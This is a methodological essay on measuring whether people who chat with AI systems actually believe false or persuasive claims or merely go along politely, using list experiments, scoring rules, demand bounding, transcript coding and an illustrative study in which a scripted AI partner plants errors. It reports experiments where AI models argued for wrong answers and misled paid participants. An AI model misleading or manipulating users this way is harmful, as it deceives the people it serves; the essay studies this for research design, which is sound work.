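The list needs both true and false statements so that researchers can calculate d' (how well judges tell them apart) and c (how far judges lean towards answering "true" or "false"). Some people who never talked to the chatbot should answer it too, because many people already believe the Einstein myth. Even then, the answers show only what judges believe when they see the list, and a judge may not doubt a claim until it appears there.

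As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested accusing wording against neutral wording in a study of AI deception. The nearest evidence comes from politics. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better or worse. The question mentioned either President Obama, a Democrat, or the Republican Congress. On a 100-point scale, people rated the same figures about 5 to 10 points lower when the question named the opposing party. The effect may be smaller in an AI study, since few people feel as strongly about a chatbot as about a rival party, but "How accurate was the chatbot's claim?" may still get a different answer from "How accurate is this claim?"

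Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used neutral wording in two new experiments on conspiracy beliefs. They asked participants how confident they were that a statement was true, without mentioning the AI. But after the second rating, they asked participants whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive about the AI's comments. Anyone who had lowered their rating out of politeness would have had to make up a reason, so these explanations are weaker evidence than the ratings.

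### Keeping the answer private

Researchers can move the questions to a form that the chatbot can't see, as in the same-computer experiments. To rule out politeness to the chatbot's makers as well, someone other than them has to ask the questions, ideally in a survey that never mentions the chatbot.

Privacy doesn't always make people more candid. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) reviews experiments in which people divided money anonymously. Two found that anonymity could change how generous people were, and another found little effect. One economist suggested that the precautions had influenced people. They may take an elaborate procedure for hiding everybody's choices as a sign that the researchers expect selfish ones. Similarly, a judge told three times that the chatbot's makers will never see the answers may conclude that the study is looking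 for complaints.

Keeping answers private also does little to stop pride from distorting them. Someone who doesn't want to think of themselves as gullible can deny having believed a false claim even when nobody will ever know the answer was theirs.

### Hiding one answer among several

A list experiment lets people admit something without the researcher learning who admitted it. Half the judges see three harmless statements, such as "I drank coffee today", and report how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I believed something false that the chatbot told me". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.8, about 30% of judges believed something false.

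The harmless statements add a lot of noise. Suppose that there are 1,000 judges and each harmless statement is true of half of them, independently of the others. The harmless count then has a variance of 0.75, and the sensitive statement adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the group that sees it. With 500 judges in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.75/500 + 0.96/500) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points

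Asking all 1,000 judges directly would give a standard error of about 1.4 points. The list experiment would need about 16 times as many judges to be as precise.

In this example, the list experiment gives a better estimate than direct questioning only if politeness or embarrassment shifts the direct answers by more than about 6 points. With 200 judges, a more typical number for an AI study, the shift would have to be about 13 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, analysed 30 years of list experiments and found that such shifts were typically smaller than 10 points and in some areas close to zero. Those experiments mostly covered sensitive political subjects, and admitting to having believed a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to be more embarrassing than admitting to having sold one's vote. A small AI study will therefore usually get a better estimate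 by asking directly.

Randomised response needs fewer judges, though still a little over four times as many as a direct question. Each judge tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Of 1,000 judges, about 500 say yes because of the coin. If 650 say yes in total, the other 150 are among the 500 who answered truthfully, which again gives 30%. The method depends on people following an odd instruction. If 50 of the 500 who got heads can't bring themselves to say "yes, it fooled me", the total drops to 600 and the estimate to 20%.

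Both methods protect individuals from exposure, but they don't stop a judge who wants the chatbot to look good from answering falsely, since a false answer still improves the total. List experiments also have problems at the extremes, because a judge for whom all four statements are true can't answer "four" without revealing that the sensitive one is true. Neither method shows which judges believed the claim, so researchers can't directly compare a judge's answer with what that judge wrote in the conversation.

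### Paying for the right answer

Paying judges for accuracy gives them a reason to report what they believe, provided the money matters more to them than any other motive. When judges choose between two answers, a bonus for the correct one is enough. To learn how sure a judge is, researchers need a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that earns judges the most, on average, when they state the probability they believe.

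One such rule pays $1 minus the square of the error. The error is the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a judge privately thinks there is a 20% chance that Einstein failed mathematics.

| Judge says | Pays if the claim is false | Pays if the claim is true | Average payment the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
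| 0% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.80 |
| 20% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.84 |
| 30% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.83 |
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 80% | $0.36 | $0.96 | $0.48 |

A judge who believes the probability is 20% expects to earn the most by saying 20% when the payment is $1 minus the squared error. The error has to be squared because, if the payment were $1 minus the error itself, the judge would expect to earn the most by saying 0%.

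The table also shows that agreeing fully with the chatbot is expensive, but moving ten points towards it costs only one cent. Persuasion studies often find average shifts of about ten points, so a scoring rule with a $1 prize offers little protection against the polite concessions that matter most there. A $10 prize would raise the cost to ten cents. Cautious judges may also say 50% because, with a $1 prize, that answer guarantees them 75 cents. Researchers can reduce that temptation by making the score a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money.

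The best-known evidence that payment changes answers comes from questions about political facts. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about matters of record, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap. Many people were apparently aware that they didn't know the answer, and had been giving the one that favoured their party.

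Paying judges for "don't know" separates guesses from beliefs. If "don't know" earns 60% of the bonus for a correct answer, a judge who is less than 60% sure of an answer earns more on average by choosing "don't know". Without that option, a judge with no idea has to guess, and loses nothing by repeating what the chatbot said.

Later researchers have questioned how much of the partisan gap was insincere. Payment can also make people think harder, so someone who would have sincerely assumed the worst of the other party may try to remember the figures instead. In 2021, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people look for information before answering and found that insincere answers widened the gap only modestly. The same doubt applies to AI studies. If judges who expect payment accept fewer of a chatbot's false claims than judges who don't, they may be more honest or just more careful. Ordinary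 users aren't paid to be careful, so paid answers could make a chatbot look less misleading than it is in everyday use.

### Paid answers to a misleading AI

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers while a partner tried to mislead them on about half the questions. Each of 888 people answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model. Those with a partner knew that it could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The researchers also paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for.

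| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

The people misled by Claude got about 15 more questions wrong per 100 than those working alone. They lost money by agreeing with it, and nobody asked them whether it had lied, so politeness probably doesn't explain most of those errors. But the experiment had no unpaid group, so it doesn't show how much payment changed the answers.

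It also doesn't show that people believed every answer they chose. A quiz taker who has no idea which of two answers is right, but thinks their partner is right, say, 55% of the time, should take the partner's answer every time. In the data, this person looks fully convinced, although their confidence has risen only from 50% to 55%. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who followed an AI's advice and then rated it as unreliable may have been reasoning this way.

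A scoring rule would reveal the difference, since this person would state 55%. Liu and colleagues did ask quiz takers how confident they were, and found that those who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while an AI argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow it afterwards. People who had recognised Claude's bad advice followed Claude's advice on 60.5% of later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Bad advice from a person did not reliably change how often people followed that person later. If people had been following their partner to be agreeable, one piece of bad advice from an AI should have made less difference.

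Paying for correct answers raises another problem when people distrust the official answer. Someone who believes that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft can guess that the researchers will score the claim as false, and can say "false" to earn the bonus while still believing it. Payment thus rewards judges for predicting the answer key, which matches their belief only if they trust the key. It therefore works badly for conspiracy theories, though it works well for facts that few people dispute, such as the date of a battle.

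Researchers can check whether a judge believes a claim by asking about something that follows from it but never came up in the conversation. A judge who believes that Einstein failed mathematics should expect his school certificate to show a poor mark in it, while one who was only repeating the chatbot's answer would not.

### Opinions have no answer key

Researchers can't pay judges for a correct opinion on whether parents should track their children by GPS, and paying them to agree or to change their minds would produce the result the study is meant to measure. In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed an alternative called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be, and a formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the most, but few judges will follow the reasoning,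 so they have to take the researcher's word for it.

A simpler method is to make people give up money to act on their opinion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose a product with help from an AI that was promoting some of the options, then decided whether to keep it or take cash instead. If people had chosen a product only to go along with the AI, they should readily have given it up for money. With $1 on offer, about 35% of people kept their product without any persuasion, which left room for the AI to raise or lower the figure. Neither choice was the "correct" one, so people who wanted to please had less to guide them than they would on a rating scale.

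Actions can also measure something different from opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than talking to an AI about a neutral topic did. But across different models and types of conversation, the effect on signing was unrelated to the effect on stated attitudes. The attitude ratings may have partly reflected politeness, or people may have signed for reasons other than a change of mind, for instance because the AI reminded them of a cause they already supported. Signing takes little effort, so people could even have signed to please the researchers.

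### Telling people which answer is hoped for

When researchers can't stop participants from wanting to please them, they can measure how much that could change the answers. In De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's method, called demand bounding, researchers tell some participants that they hope for a high answer and others that they hope for a low one. If these open hints barely change the answers, any accidental hints in the original study probably didn't change them much either.

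In a hypothetical persuasion study, judges rate their agreement out of 100 after talking to either a persuasive AI or a neutral one. The researchers tell some judges in each group that they expect high agreement, tell others that they expect low agreement, and give the rest no hint.

| Conversation | Hint: low agreement | No hint | Hint: high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive AI | 55 | 57 | 59 |
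| Neutral AI | 47 | 48 | 49 |

The ordinary estimate of the AI's effect is 57 − 48 = 9 points. For the lowest plausible effect, the researchers assume that accidental hints raised the persuaded group's ratings and lowered the neutral group's, so they compare opposite corners of the table: 55 − 49 = 6. For the highest, they assume the reverse and get 59 − 47 = 12. Because even the lowest estimate is above zero, the wish to please could have changed the size of the effect but couldn't have produced all of it.

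de Quidt and colleagues tried two kinds of hint on about 19,000 people in seven online experiments, which covered 11 standard tasks such as sharing money or investing it. A weak hint said what the researchers expected people to do. A strong one began "You will do us a favor if you" and named the action. The gap between people who got opposite weak hints averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With strong hints it averaged 0.6, and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, those averages come to about 3 and 15 points. Weak hints would then leave most of a nine-point persuasion effect standing, whereas strong ones could account for all of it. Ratings of opinions may respond differently from decisions about money, though.

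The method assumes that any people who do the opposite of what the researchers ask are too few to reverse the average. When de Quidt and colleagues had people do the same task before and after a strong hint, about 65% moved in the direction requested, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. The method also assumes that the open hint is at least as powerful as any accidental one. A weak hint is probably powerful enough in an anonymous online survey, but it might not be in a face-to-face interview like those in the Bangalore phone study.

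Demand bounding doesn't cover tact towards the chatbot. A judge who agrees because a flat refusal would feel rude may be unaffected by what the researchers hope for. The judge would then concede equally in every column of the table, so the bounds would be narrow but wrong.

### Why survey participants rarely help

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people who know a study's hypothesis help to confirm it. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, people chose between news stories from outlets with different political leanings. Some participants received no information about the purpose, some a hint, and some a plain statement of the expected result. In two of the experiments, the researchers told some participants to expect one result and others to expect the opposite. The hints and statements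 did not reliably push the results towards the stated hypothesis.

The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military action and by about 5 points in one on welfare. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company. So at least some participants could produce the expected result but didn't do so unless they were paid.

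Many of the others may not have read the instructions. When the researchers stated the hypothesis in the news experiment, the share of people who could later pick it from a list rose by only 19 percentage points. If each of those extra 19 people per 100 had shifted their answer by ten points to be helpful, the average would have moved by less than two. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses a reply in which Gaurav Sood made this objection. Inattention protects a short survey from demand effects, but a judge who has spent nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about immigration has probably worked out what the study is about.

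Mummolo and Peterson also made a deliberately pessimistic estimate, based on people who had guessed an earlier hypothesis correctly. At worst, helpful participants might have inflated an average effect from about 18 percentage points to 21. A three-point error would not overturn most findings, but the AI's effect on American votes in Lin and colleagues' experiment was only two or three points.

Other experiments had similar results. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found that revealing the hypothesis changed what people thought the study was about but not how they answered. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes a harder test, in which researchers asked one group to do them a favour by choosing high and the comparison group to do so by choosing low. Even that didn't cancel or reverse any real effect, though in larger online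 samples it sometimes created an effect where there was none. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

Two recent studies come closer to AI persuasion, because they told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. In one of the *Just the Facts* experiments, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points among the 132 people who knew this beforehand, compared with 10.9 points among the 333 who had the standard conversation. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive.

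If participants had mainly wanted to help the researchers, knowing that the AI aimed to persuade them should have made them agree more. But such a warning also puts people on guard, so their resistance could have hidden some of their wish to help. A researcher could separate the two by telling every judge that the AI will try to persuade them, then telling half that the research team expects it to succeed and half that the team expects it to fail.

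## Using the conversation as evidence, with a worked study

Private questions, even paid ones, show only what judges say after a conversation, while the transcript shows what they did during it. A researcher who has both can estimate how many judges noticed an error and kept quiet about it.

### What a reply shows about the turn before it

Conversation analysts treat each turn as showing how its speaker understood the previous one, and call this the next-turn proof procedure. *Next-turn proof procedure* (van Burgsteden, 2023) gives the example of a remark about its being a beautiful day, "isn't it?", which gets the reply "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The first speaker might have wanted confirmation or the other person's own opinion. The reply supplies both, so the first speaker and a researcher can both see how the other person took the remark.

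The procedure tests understanding, though, and people can understand a claim without believing it. "Oh, interesting" shows the judge took the Einstein story as news. "So how did he get into university?" shows the judge followed the story, but a judge who thought it was nonsense could ask the same question as a trap.

Replies can also mislead us about what people understood. Van Burgsteden warns that the word "proof" is too strong, because speakers sometimes avoid the point. In one cross-examination, a lawyer suggested to a witness that she had known the defendant was interested in her, and she answered that he had asked how she'd been. She had probably understood the lawyer very well. *Misunderstanding as a resource in interaction* (Robles, 2017) describes how people can also display a misunderstanding to get out of an awkward moment. So a judge who types "Sorry, what?" after an absurd claim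 may have understood it.

### Coding a transcript

To compare hundreds of conversations, researchers need to sort the replies into categories, a step they call coding. The codes below would suit a study in which a chatbot makes a false claim.

| Code | Possible reply to the Einstein story | Other explanations besides doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | "That's a myth" | Joking, or arguing for fun |
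| Query | "Failed maths?" | Surprise, or not following |
| Hedged agreement | "I guess so, though he was a physicist" | The judge's usual way of writing |
| Test question | "Which school was that?" | Curiosity |
| Topic change | "Anyway, what about Newton?" | Nothing more to say |
| Delay | Any reply that takes unusually long | Slow reading, or a distraction |

Coders should record what the judge typed without trying to infer the motive. Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating shared understanding*, review two decades of schemes for coding repair and conclude that coders find a repair's function much harder to classify than its form. For example, "Really?" looks like a request for clarification but often just expresses surprise, so some researchers count it as repair and others don't. In a deception study it could be the only trace of doubt, so it should have its own code.

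The partner's next turn can help with such cases. Stivers and Rossi (2025) argue in *Finding codability* that codes should follow what the people in the conversation treat as relevant. If the judge says "Really?", the partner defends the claim, and the judge then argues back, both have treated the question as a challenge. This works less well if the partner is a chatbot that apologises whatever the judge says.

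Coders can also miss very tactful corrections. If Ana suggests visiting the Louvre on Tuesday, when it is closed, and Ben replies "Great, I'll book for Wednesday", he has corrected the day without mentioning a mistake. Healey and colleagues note that coding schemes based on the wording of a repair don't capture these corrections. A study of politeness should look for them specifically.

To measure delay, the software has to record when the judge starts typing, pauses and deletes text. Researchers can then compare each judge's delay after the false claim with the same judge's delay after true claims of similar length. The evidence on whether delay reveals doubt is discouraging. Zheng and colleagues asked participants to check an AI assistant's plans. In the group whose assistant asked questions first, they found no reliable difference between the time people spent on faulty plans and on correct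 ones, even though people in that group later said they had noticed 40% of the errors.

### How well coders agree

At least two people should code the same replies separately, without knowing what the judges later said in private. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 replies as challenges and agree on 94 of the 100. If each had picked ten replies at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. By a common convention, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. The repair schemes that Healey and colleagues review mostly score between about 0.64 and 0.93.

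Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In one scheme, coders answer a series of yes-or-no questions about each turn, and their average kappa was 0.76. When the scheme's designers applied it to 76 examples that experts had already analysed in print, it gave the same category as the experts in 75% of cases. The scheme does save time, since Healey and colleagues spent about twelve hours choosing and discussing four examples of repair that take under an hour to code with it.

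Planting an error makes coding easier because the coders know what a challenge has to mention. Two members of Zheng's team coded 254 written requests and reached a kappa of 0.98 on whether a request correctly identified the planted error. They agreed less about requests that asked the assistant to check something without saying it was wrong (0.79) and about complaints of errors that weren't there (0.76). A study should report kappa for each code, because agreement on hedged doubts, which matter most for politeness, could be poor even when the average is high.

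Researchers increasingly use AI models as coders, and these need checking too. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Claude to look for substantive repair after somebody challenged a post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. A person coded 55 of the same episodes and found repair in four, while GPT-5.4 found it in three and Claude in two. Similar totals don't show that they chose the same episodes. If the person and GPT-5.4 had found repair in entirely different episodes, they would still have agreed about 48 of the 55, or 87%. When a code is this rare, the check should include extra episodes that are likely to contain it.

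### The Conversational Action Test

Some researchers think the conversation should replace the verdict altogether. Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025), in *The conversational action test*, object that judges in a Turing test decide after the fact whether the answers fitted their assumptions about human intelligence. Such a verdict doesn't explain how the machine passed. During a conversation, people continually check each other's understanding, because either of them can pause to repair a misunderstanding. In a routine phone call, they rarely wonder whether the other party is human.

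To run the Conversational Action Test, researchers choose a setting that conversation analysts know well. They gather recordings of the machine in that setting and of people doing the same job, and transcribe both in detail. They then choose practices to study, such as opening a call, and define success at each. Finally, they examine whether the machine succeeds and whether the other person treats it as a competent participant, and note any problems for its designers.

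Albert and colleagues applied this to Google Duplex, which books appointments by telephone. They compared its calls with recordings of people phoning doctors' surgeries, vets and a university. Like the human callers, Duplex returned the greeting and went on to its reason for calling. When an opening went wrong, it said "Hello?" to start again, as people do, and the person who had answered greeted it a second time. It often said "um" just before giving its reason for calling, where people commonly say it.

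Duplex also handled requests to repeat something, though not very precisely. One restaurant worker apparently misheard "Wednesday the seventh" and asked whether the booking was for seven people. Duplex replied that it was for four people but didn't mention the mishearing, so the worker had to ask which day. Albert and colleagues counted this as a successful repair because the two sorted out the problem and continued with the booking.

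By that standard, a patient restaurant worker helps the machine pass. A worker who guessed that the caller was a machine but wanted the booking could have produced the same transcript. The test still suits the purpose of Albert and colleagues, who are evaluating what the caller does, not what anyone believes about it. But a researcher who wants to know whether the worker was fooled has to ask the worker.

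The evidence from Duplex is also limited. Albert and colleagues had only five complete calls and some fragments, all from publicly available recordings. Most came from Google's own promotional and technical material, and Google had an interest in publishing calls that went well. The recordings also seem to have been edited. Human staff at one time placed as many as a quarter of the service's calls, so Albert and colleagues had to assume that Duplex made the calls Google attributed to it. Korbut's *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?* uses a larger and more ordinary sample, the openings of 100 calls that a chatbot handled for a Russian municipal call centre.

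Comparing laboratory transcripts with real service calls can also help show whether judges hesitate because they are acting. Albert and colleagues describe earlier research on "mystery shoppers", people who pretended to be customers to test a vet's telephone service. Real pet owners answered questions about their animals fluently, while mystery shoppers tended to hesitate or put off answering. Judges acting out an invented task may hesitate for the same reason, and a coder could mistake that for doubt.

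### A study with a planted error

The following study shows how transcripts and private answers can be combined. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Each judge reads a fact sheet that includes a museum's opening days, then spends ten minutes planning a day trip by text chat with a partner, an AI system following a script. In half the chats, the partner suggests visiting the museum on a Tuesday, when it is closed. In the other half, the control, it suggests a Thursday at the same point. Coders record whether the judge challenges the suggestion.

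If the judge does challenge it, the partner says they can settle the day later. An apology would reveal to the judge that there had been an error, and a firm denial might persuade the judge that there hadn't.

Afterwards, an outside survey company tells the judge that half the chats contained a suggestion that contradicted the fact sheet, and asks whether theirs did. The company pays a bonus for the right answer and doesn't pass individual answers to the partner. The control makes the statement about half the chats true, so the researchers don't have to mislead anyone at this stage, unlike in the crossed-chat experiment.

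Researchers first need to test how hard the error is to spot. If everyone spots it or nobody does, they can't learn much about silence. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors after a pilot because so few people found them. They also rotated 18 errors among their participants, which is sensible because people may react differently to different errors. The position of an error can also matter. People named an error 23% of the time when it was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked their preferences about, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

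The control is needed because people can usually find something odd if a researcher asks. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, many participants first said they had noticed no difference between two chatbots, but listed some when the researchers pressed them. Pressing people in the same way after they had used two identical chatbots would show how many differences they imagine. Zheng and colleagues had no equivalent check, because they never asked participants about an error that hadn't occurred. Their participants said they had noticed 45% of the errors. If 10% of people who missed an error claimed to have noticed it, the true figure would be about 39%.

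### Estimating noticing and silence

The calculation uses three shares:

- h is the share of judges who report an error in chats that contained one.
- f is the share who report an error in the control chats.
- q is the share who challenge the error during the chat.

Let n be the unknown share who noticed the error. Assume that everyone who noticed reports it, and that those who missed it say yes as often as judges in the control group do. The reports then come from n judges who noticed and a fraction f of the rest:

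h = n + (1 − n)f

Rearranging gives n = (h − f) / (1 − f), the same correction for chance used in kappa. If everyone who challenged the error had noticed it, then among those who noticed, the share who kept quiet is s = 1 − q/n.

Suppose that h is 0.58, f is 0.30 and q is 0.20. Then:

n = (0.58 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.40

s = 1 − 0.20/0.40 = 0.50

Of every 100 judges, 60 didn't notice the error, 20 noticed and challenged it, and 20 noticed but kept quiet. The 58 who reported noticing it were the 40 who had and 18 of the 60 who hadn't. A researcher who believed all 58 would conclude that 38 judges had noticed but kept quiet, almost twice the real number.

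Politeness in the chat could account for at most those 20 quiet judges. Some may have kept quiet because they wanted to finish the task, and others because they didn't care which day they went. Zheng and colleagues invited participants to request changes to a plan, but participants still accepted the faulty part in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the error.

The estimates also depend on the assumptions. In the table, h stays at 58% and q at 20%, and one assumption at a time is wrong.

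| What is really happening (illustrative) | Noticed during the chat | Kept quiet, of those who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 40% | 50% |
| Judges who missed the error say yes 20% of the time | 48% | 58% |
| Judges who missed the error say yes 40% of the time | 30% | 33% |
| A tenth of those who noticed deny it, even for money | 47% | 57% |
| 10 of every 100 judges realise only when the survey asks | 30% | 33% |
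| 3% of those who missed the error query the day anyway | 40% | 55% |

Late realisation is the most awkward of these problems, and the control can't correct for it. A judge may remember the word "Tuesday" but not think of the opening days until the survey company asks, and then truthfully report an error. That judge hadn't noticed the error during the chat, so had nothing to keep quiet about. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by stopping a random group of chats straight after the error and asking those judges at once. More reports from this group than from the others would suggest that some of the others forgot the error, and fewer would suggest that some realised it late, though the two effects could cancel out.

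Another check is to ask judges who report an error to pick it out from a list of 20 suggestions. The other 19 should also contradict the fact sheet, or the real one would stand out even to judges who missed it. In this example, the 40 who noticed the error should pick it, and about one of the 18 guessers should pick it by luck. If only 25 judges pick it, the estimate of 40 is probably too high, or some judges have forgotten the details.

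The formula also treats noticing as all or nothing. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had only suspected a problem accepted the faulty part of the plan 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing (92%). If suspicion usually has so little effect on behaviour, this simplification may do little harm. Asking judges how sure they are would show how many fall in between.

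Chance adds further uncertainty. With 200 judges in chats with the error and 200 in the control, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way for n and about 16 for s. The study could therefore show that some judges had kept quiet, but not whether they made up a third or nearly two-thirds of those who noticed the error.

### Separating agreement from belief

The Tuesday error shows which judges noticed the mistake and spoke up. To study belief, the researchers need a claim that judges can't check against a sheet, such as the Einstein myth. They should test it on different judges, because someone who has just caught the partner in one mistake may distrust everything else it says.

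In this part of the study, the partner says that Einstein failed mathematics at school and asks whether the judge thinks that's true. Later, the survey company asks the judge the same question privately and pays for the right answer. It also asks people who never had a chat. Suppose 70% of judges agree with the claim in the chat, 50% give the false answer privately, and 35% of the people who never had a chat give it.

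| Out of 100 judges (illustrative) | Number |
|---|---|
| Would have given the false answer without a chat | 35 |
| Give it privately because of the chat (50 − 35) | 15 |
| Agree in the chat but not privately (70 − 50) | 20 |
| Agree neither in the chat nor privately | 30 |

On these figures, 20 points of the agreement come from people going along without being persuaded, and 15 come from persuasion, which is also deception here because the script was designed to create a false belief. A researcher with only the transcript might count all 35 points as persuasion.

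The partner has to ask its question directly because otherwise the result depends on what the coders count as agreement. Suppose that, of 100 judges, 45 say outright that they believe the story and 25 say something like "oh, interesting". If coders count both groups, agreement is 70%, which is 20 points above the private figure of 50%, and those 20 points are the estimate of going along. If they count only the clear statements, agreement is 45% and the estimate falls to minus 5 points. A direct question avoids this problem, but it puts more pressure on judges to agree than an ordinary chat would.

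The 20 points are a net figure. If 25 judges agreed only in the chat while 5 argued with the partner but privately believed it, the difference would still be 20. Researchers can count both groups by comparing each judge's private answer with the transcript.

Some of the 20 may also have changed their minds between the two answers, perhaps because the bonus made them think harder. An extra group that answers privately without a bonus would help separate the effects of privacy and the bonus. If 60% of that group gave the false answer, privacy would account for 10 of the 20 points and the bonus for the other 10.

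Some of the 15 points of persuasion may come from judges who were only guessing, and asking judges for a probability would identify them. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the 15 points is also about 10 points either way.

### Changing the partner, the questioner and the rules

To find out why judges keep quiet or go along, the researchers can vary three things independently. They tell half the judges that the partner is a person and half that it is an AI, using the same script for both. They tell half that objections are welcome and don't mention objections to the rest. Before the paid question, they also ask an unpaid one about whether the partner said anything wrong, and vary whether it comes from the partner in the chat window, the team that built the system, or the outside company.

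| Explanation | "Person" or "AI" partner | Who asks the unpaid question | Permission to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice | n is low for both | Few reports to anyone | Little change, unless judges look harder |
| Real belief | False answers stay high in private for both | No difference | Little change |
| Sparing the partner | More silence with a "person" | Fewest reports to the partner | Silence falls, mostly with a "person" |
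| Sparing the researchers | More silence with an "AI" that they built | Fewest reports to the builders | Silence falls if the builders give the permission |
| Helping the researchers | Depends on what judges think the study is for | Reports follow what the questioner seems to want | Reports rise in the control too |
| Getting on with the task | Similar silence with both | No difference | Little change if objecting still takes time |

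The effect of the partner's label could be hard to interpret, because Corti and Gillespie's results suggest that people make less effort with a known chatbot. Less effort should increase silence with an "AI", while less tact should reduce it, so the two could cancel out. Permission can help to separate them, because it should remove a tactful judge's reason for silence but shouldn't make an indifferent judge care about the error.

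Judges who fear looking foolish could produce much the same pattern as judges who want to spare their partner. To tell the two motives apart, the researchers could let half the judges keep the fact sheet on screen. Judges who can see that the museum is closed on Tuesdays have less reason to fear being wrong, but a correction would embarrass the partner just as much. Judges with the sheet may also notice more errors, so the comparison should use s rather than the number of challenges.

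To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in s between "person" and "AI", a study like this would need about 900 judges with the error and 900 controls under each label, or 3,600 in total. The same judges can be used to compare results with and without permission. But testing whether permission matters more with a "person" than with an "AI" would take roughly 14,000 judges.

### Permission can also make judges suspicious

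"Please say so if your partner gets anything wrong" gives judges permission to object, but it also suggests that the partner will make mistakes. Judges may then read more carefully and guess more freely. Suppose that permission has these effects:

| Illustrative result | No permission | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge the error (q) | 20% | 36% |
| Report it privately (h) | 58% | 72% |
| Report an error in the control (f) | 30% | 44% |
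| Noticed (n) | 40% | 50% |
| Kept quiet, of those who noticed (s) | 50% | 28% |

Challenges rise by 16 points, partly because more judges notice something and partly because politeness holds fewer of them back. If half of those who noticed had still kept quiet, the rise in noticing alone would have increased challenges by 5 points, to 25%. The other 11 points come from judges being more willing to speak. A study that counted only challenges would have attributed all 16 points to permission.

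Wording such as "Your partner doesn't mind being corrected" can reduce the problem, because it gives permission with less of a hint that there will be something to correct. The researchers could also warn another group of participants that partners sometimes make mistakes, without inviting the participants to object. If the warning increases challenges as much as permission does, alertness explains the increase better than politeness does.

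### Debriefing the judges

The researchers misled some judges about who their partner was and planted false information, so they need an ethics committee's approval beforehand and a proper explanation for participants at the end. They should tell judges who thought they were chatting with a person that it was an AI, and tell all judges which statements were false and what the truth is. A general notice that some statements were inaccurate is not enough for somebody who now believes that Einstein failed mathematics. Participants who had no chat should get the correction too, since a third of them already believed the myth and the survey may have reminded them of it.

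The explanation has to come after the last question, because giving it earlier would change the answers. If the researchers want to see whether a false belief lasts a month, they have to leave it uncorrected for that long, which is defensible for a story about Einstein's school marks but not for a claim about medicines. They also need a way to reach people who drop out.

Judges may be embarrassed to learn that they missed an obvious error or agreed with a false claim. The researchers can tell them truthfully that many people do the same, and should let them withdraw their data without giving a reason. But if the judges who went along with the partner are the most likely to withdraw, the remaining data will understate politeness, so the researchers should report how many withdrew from each group.
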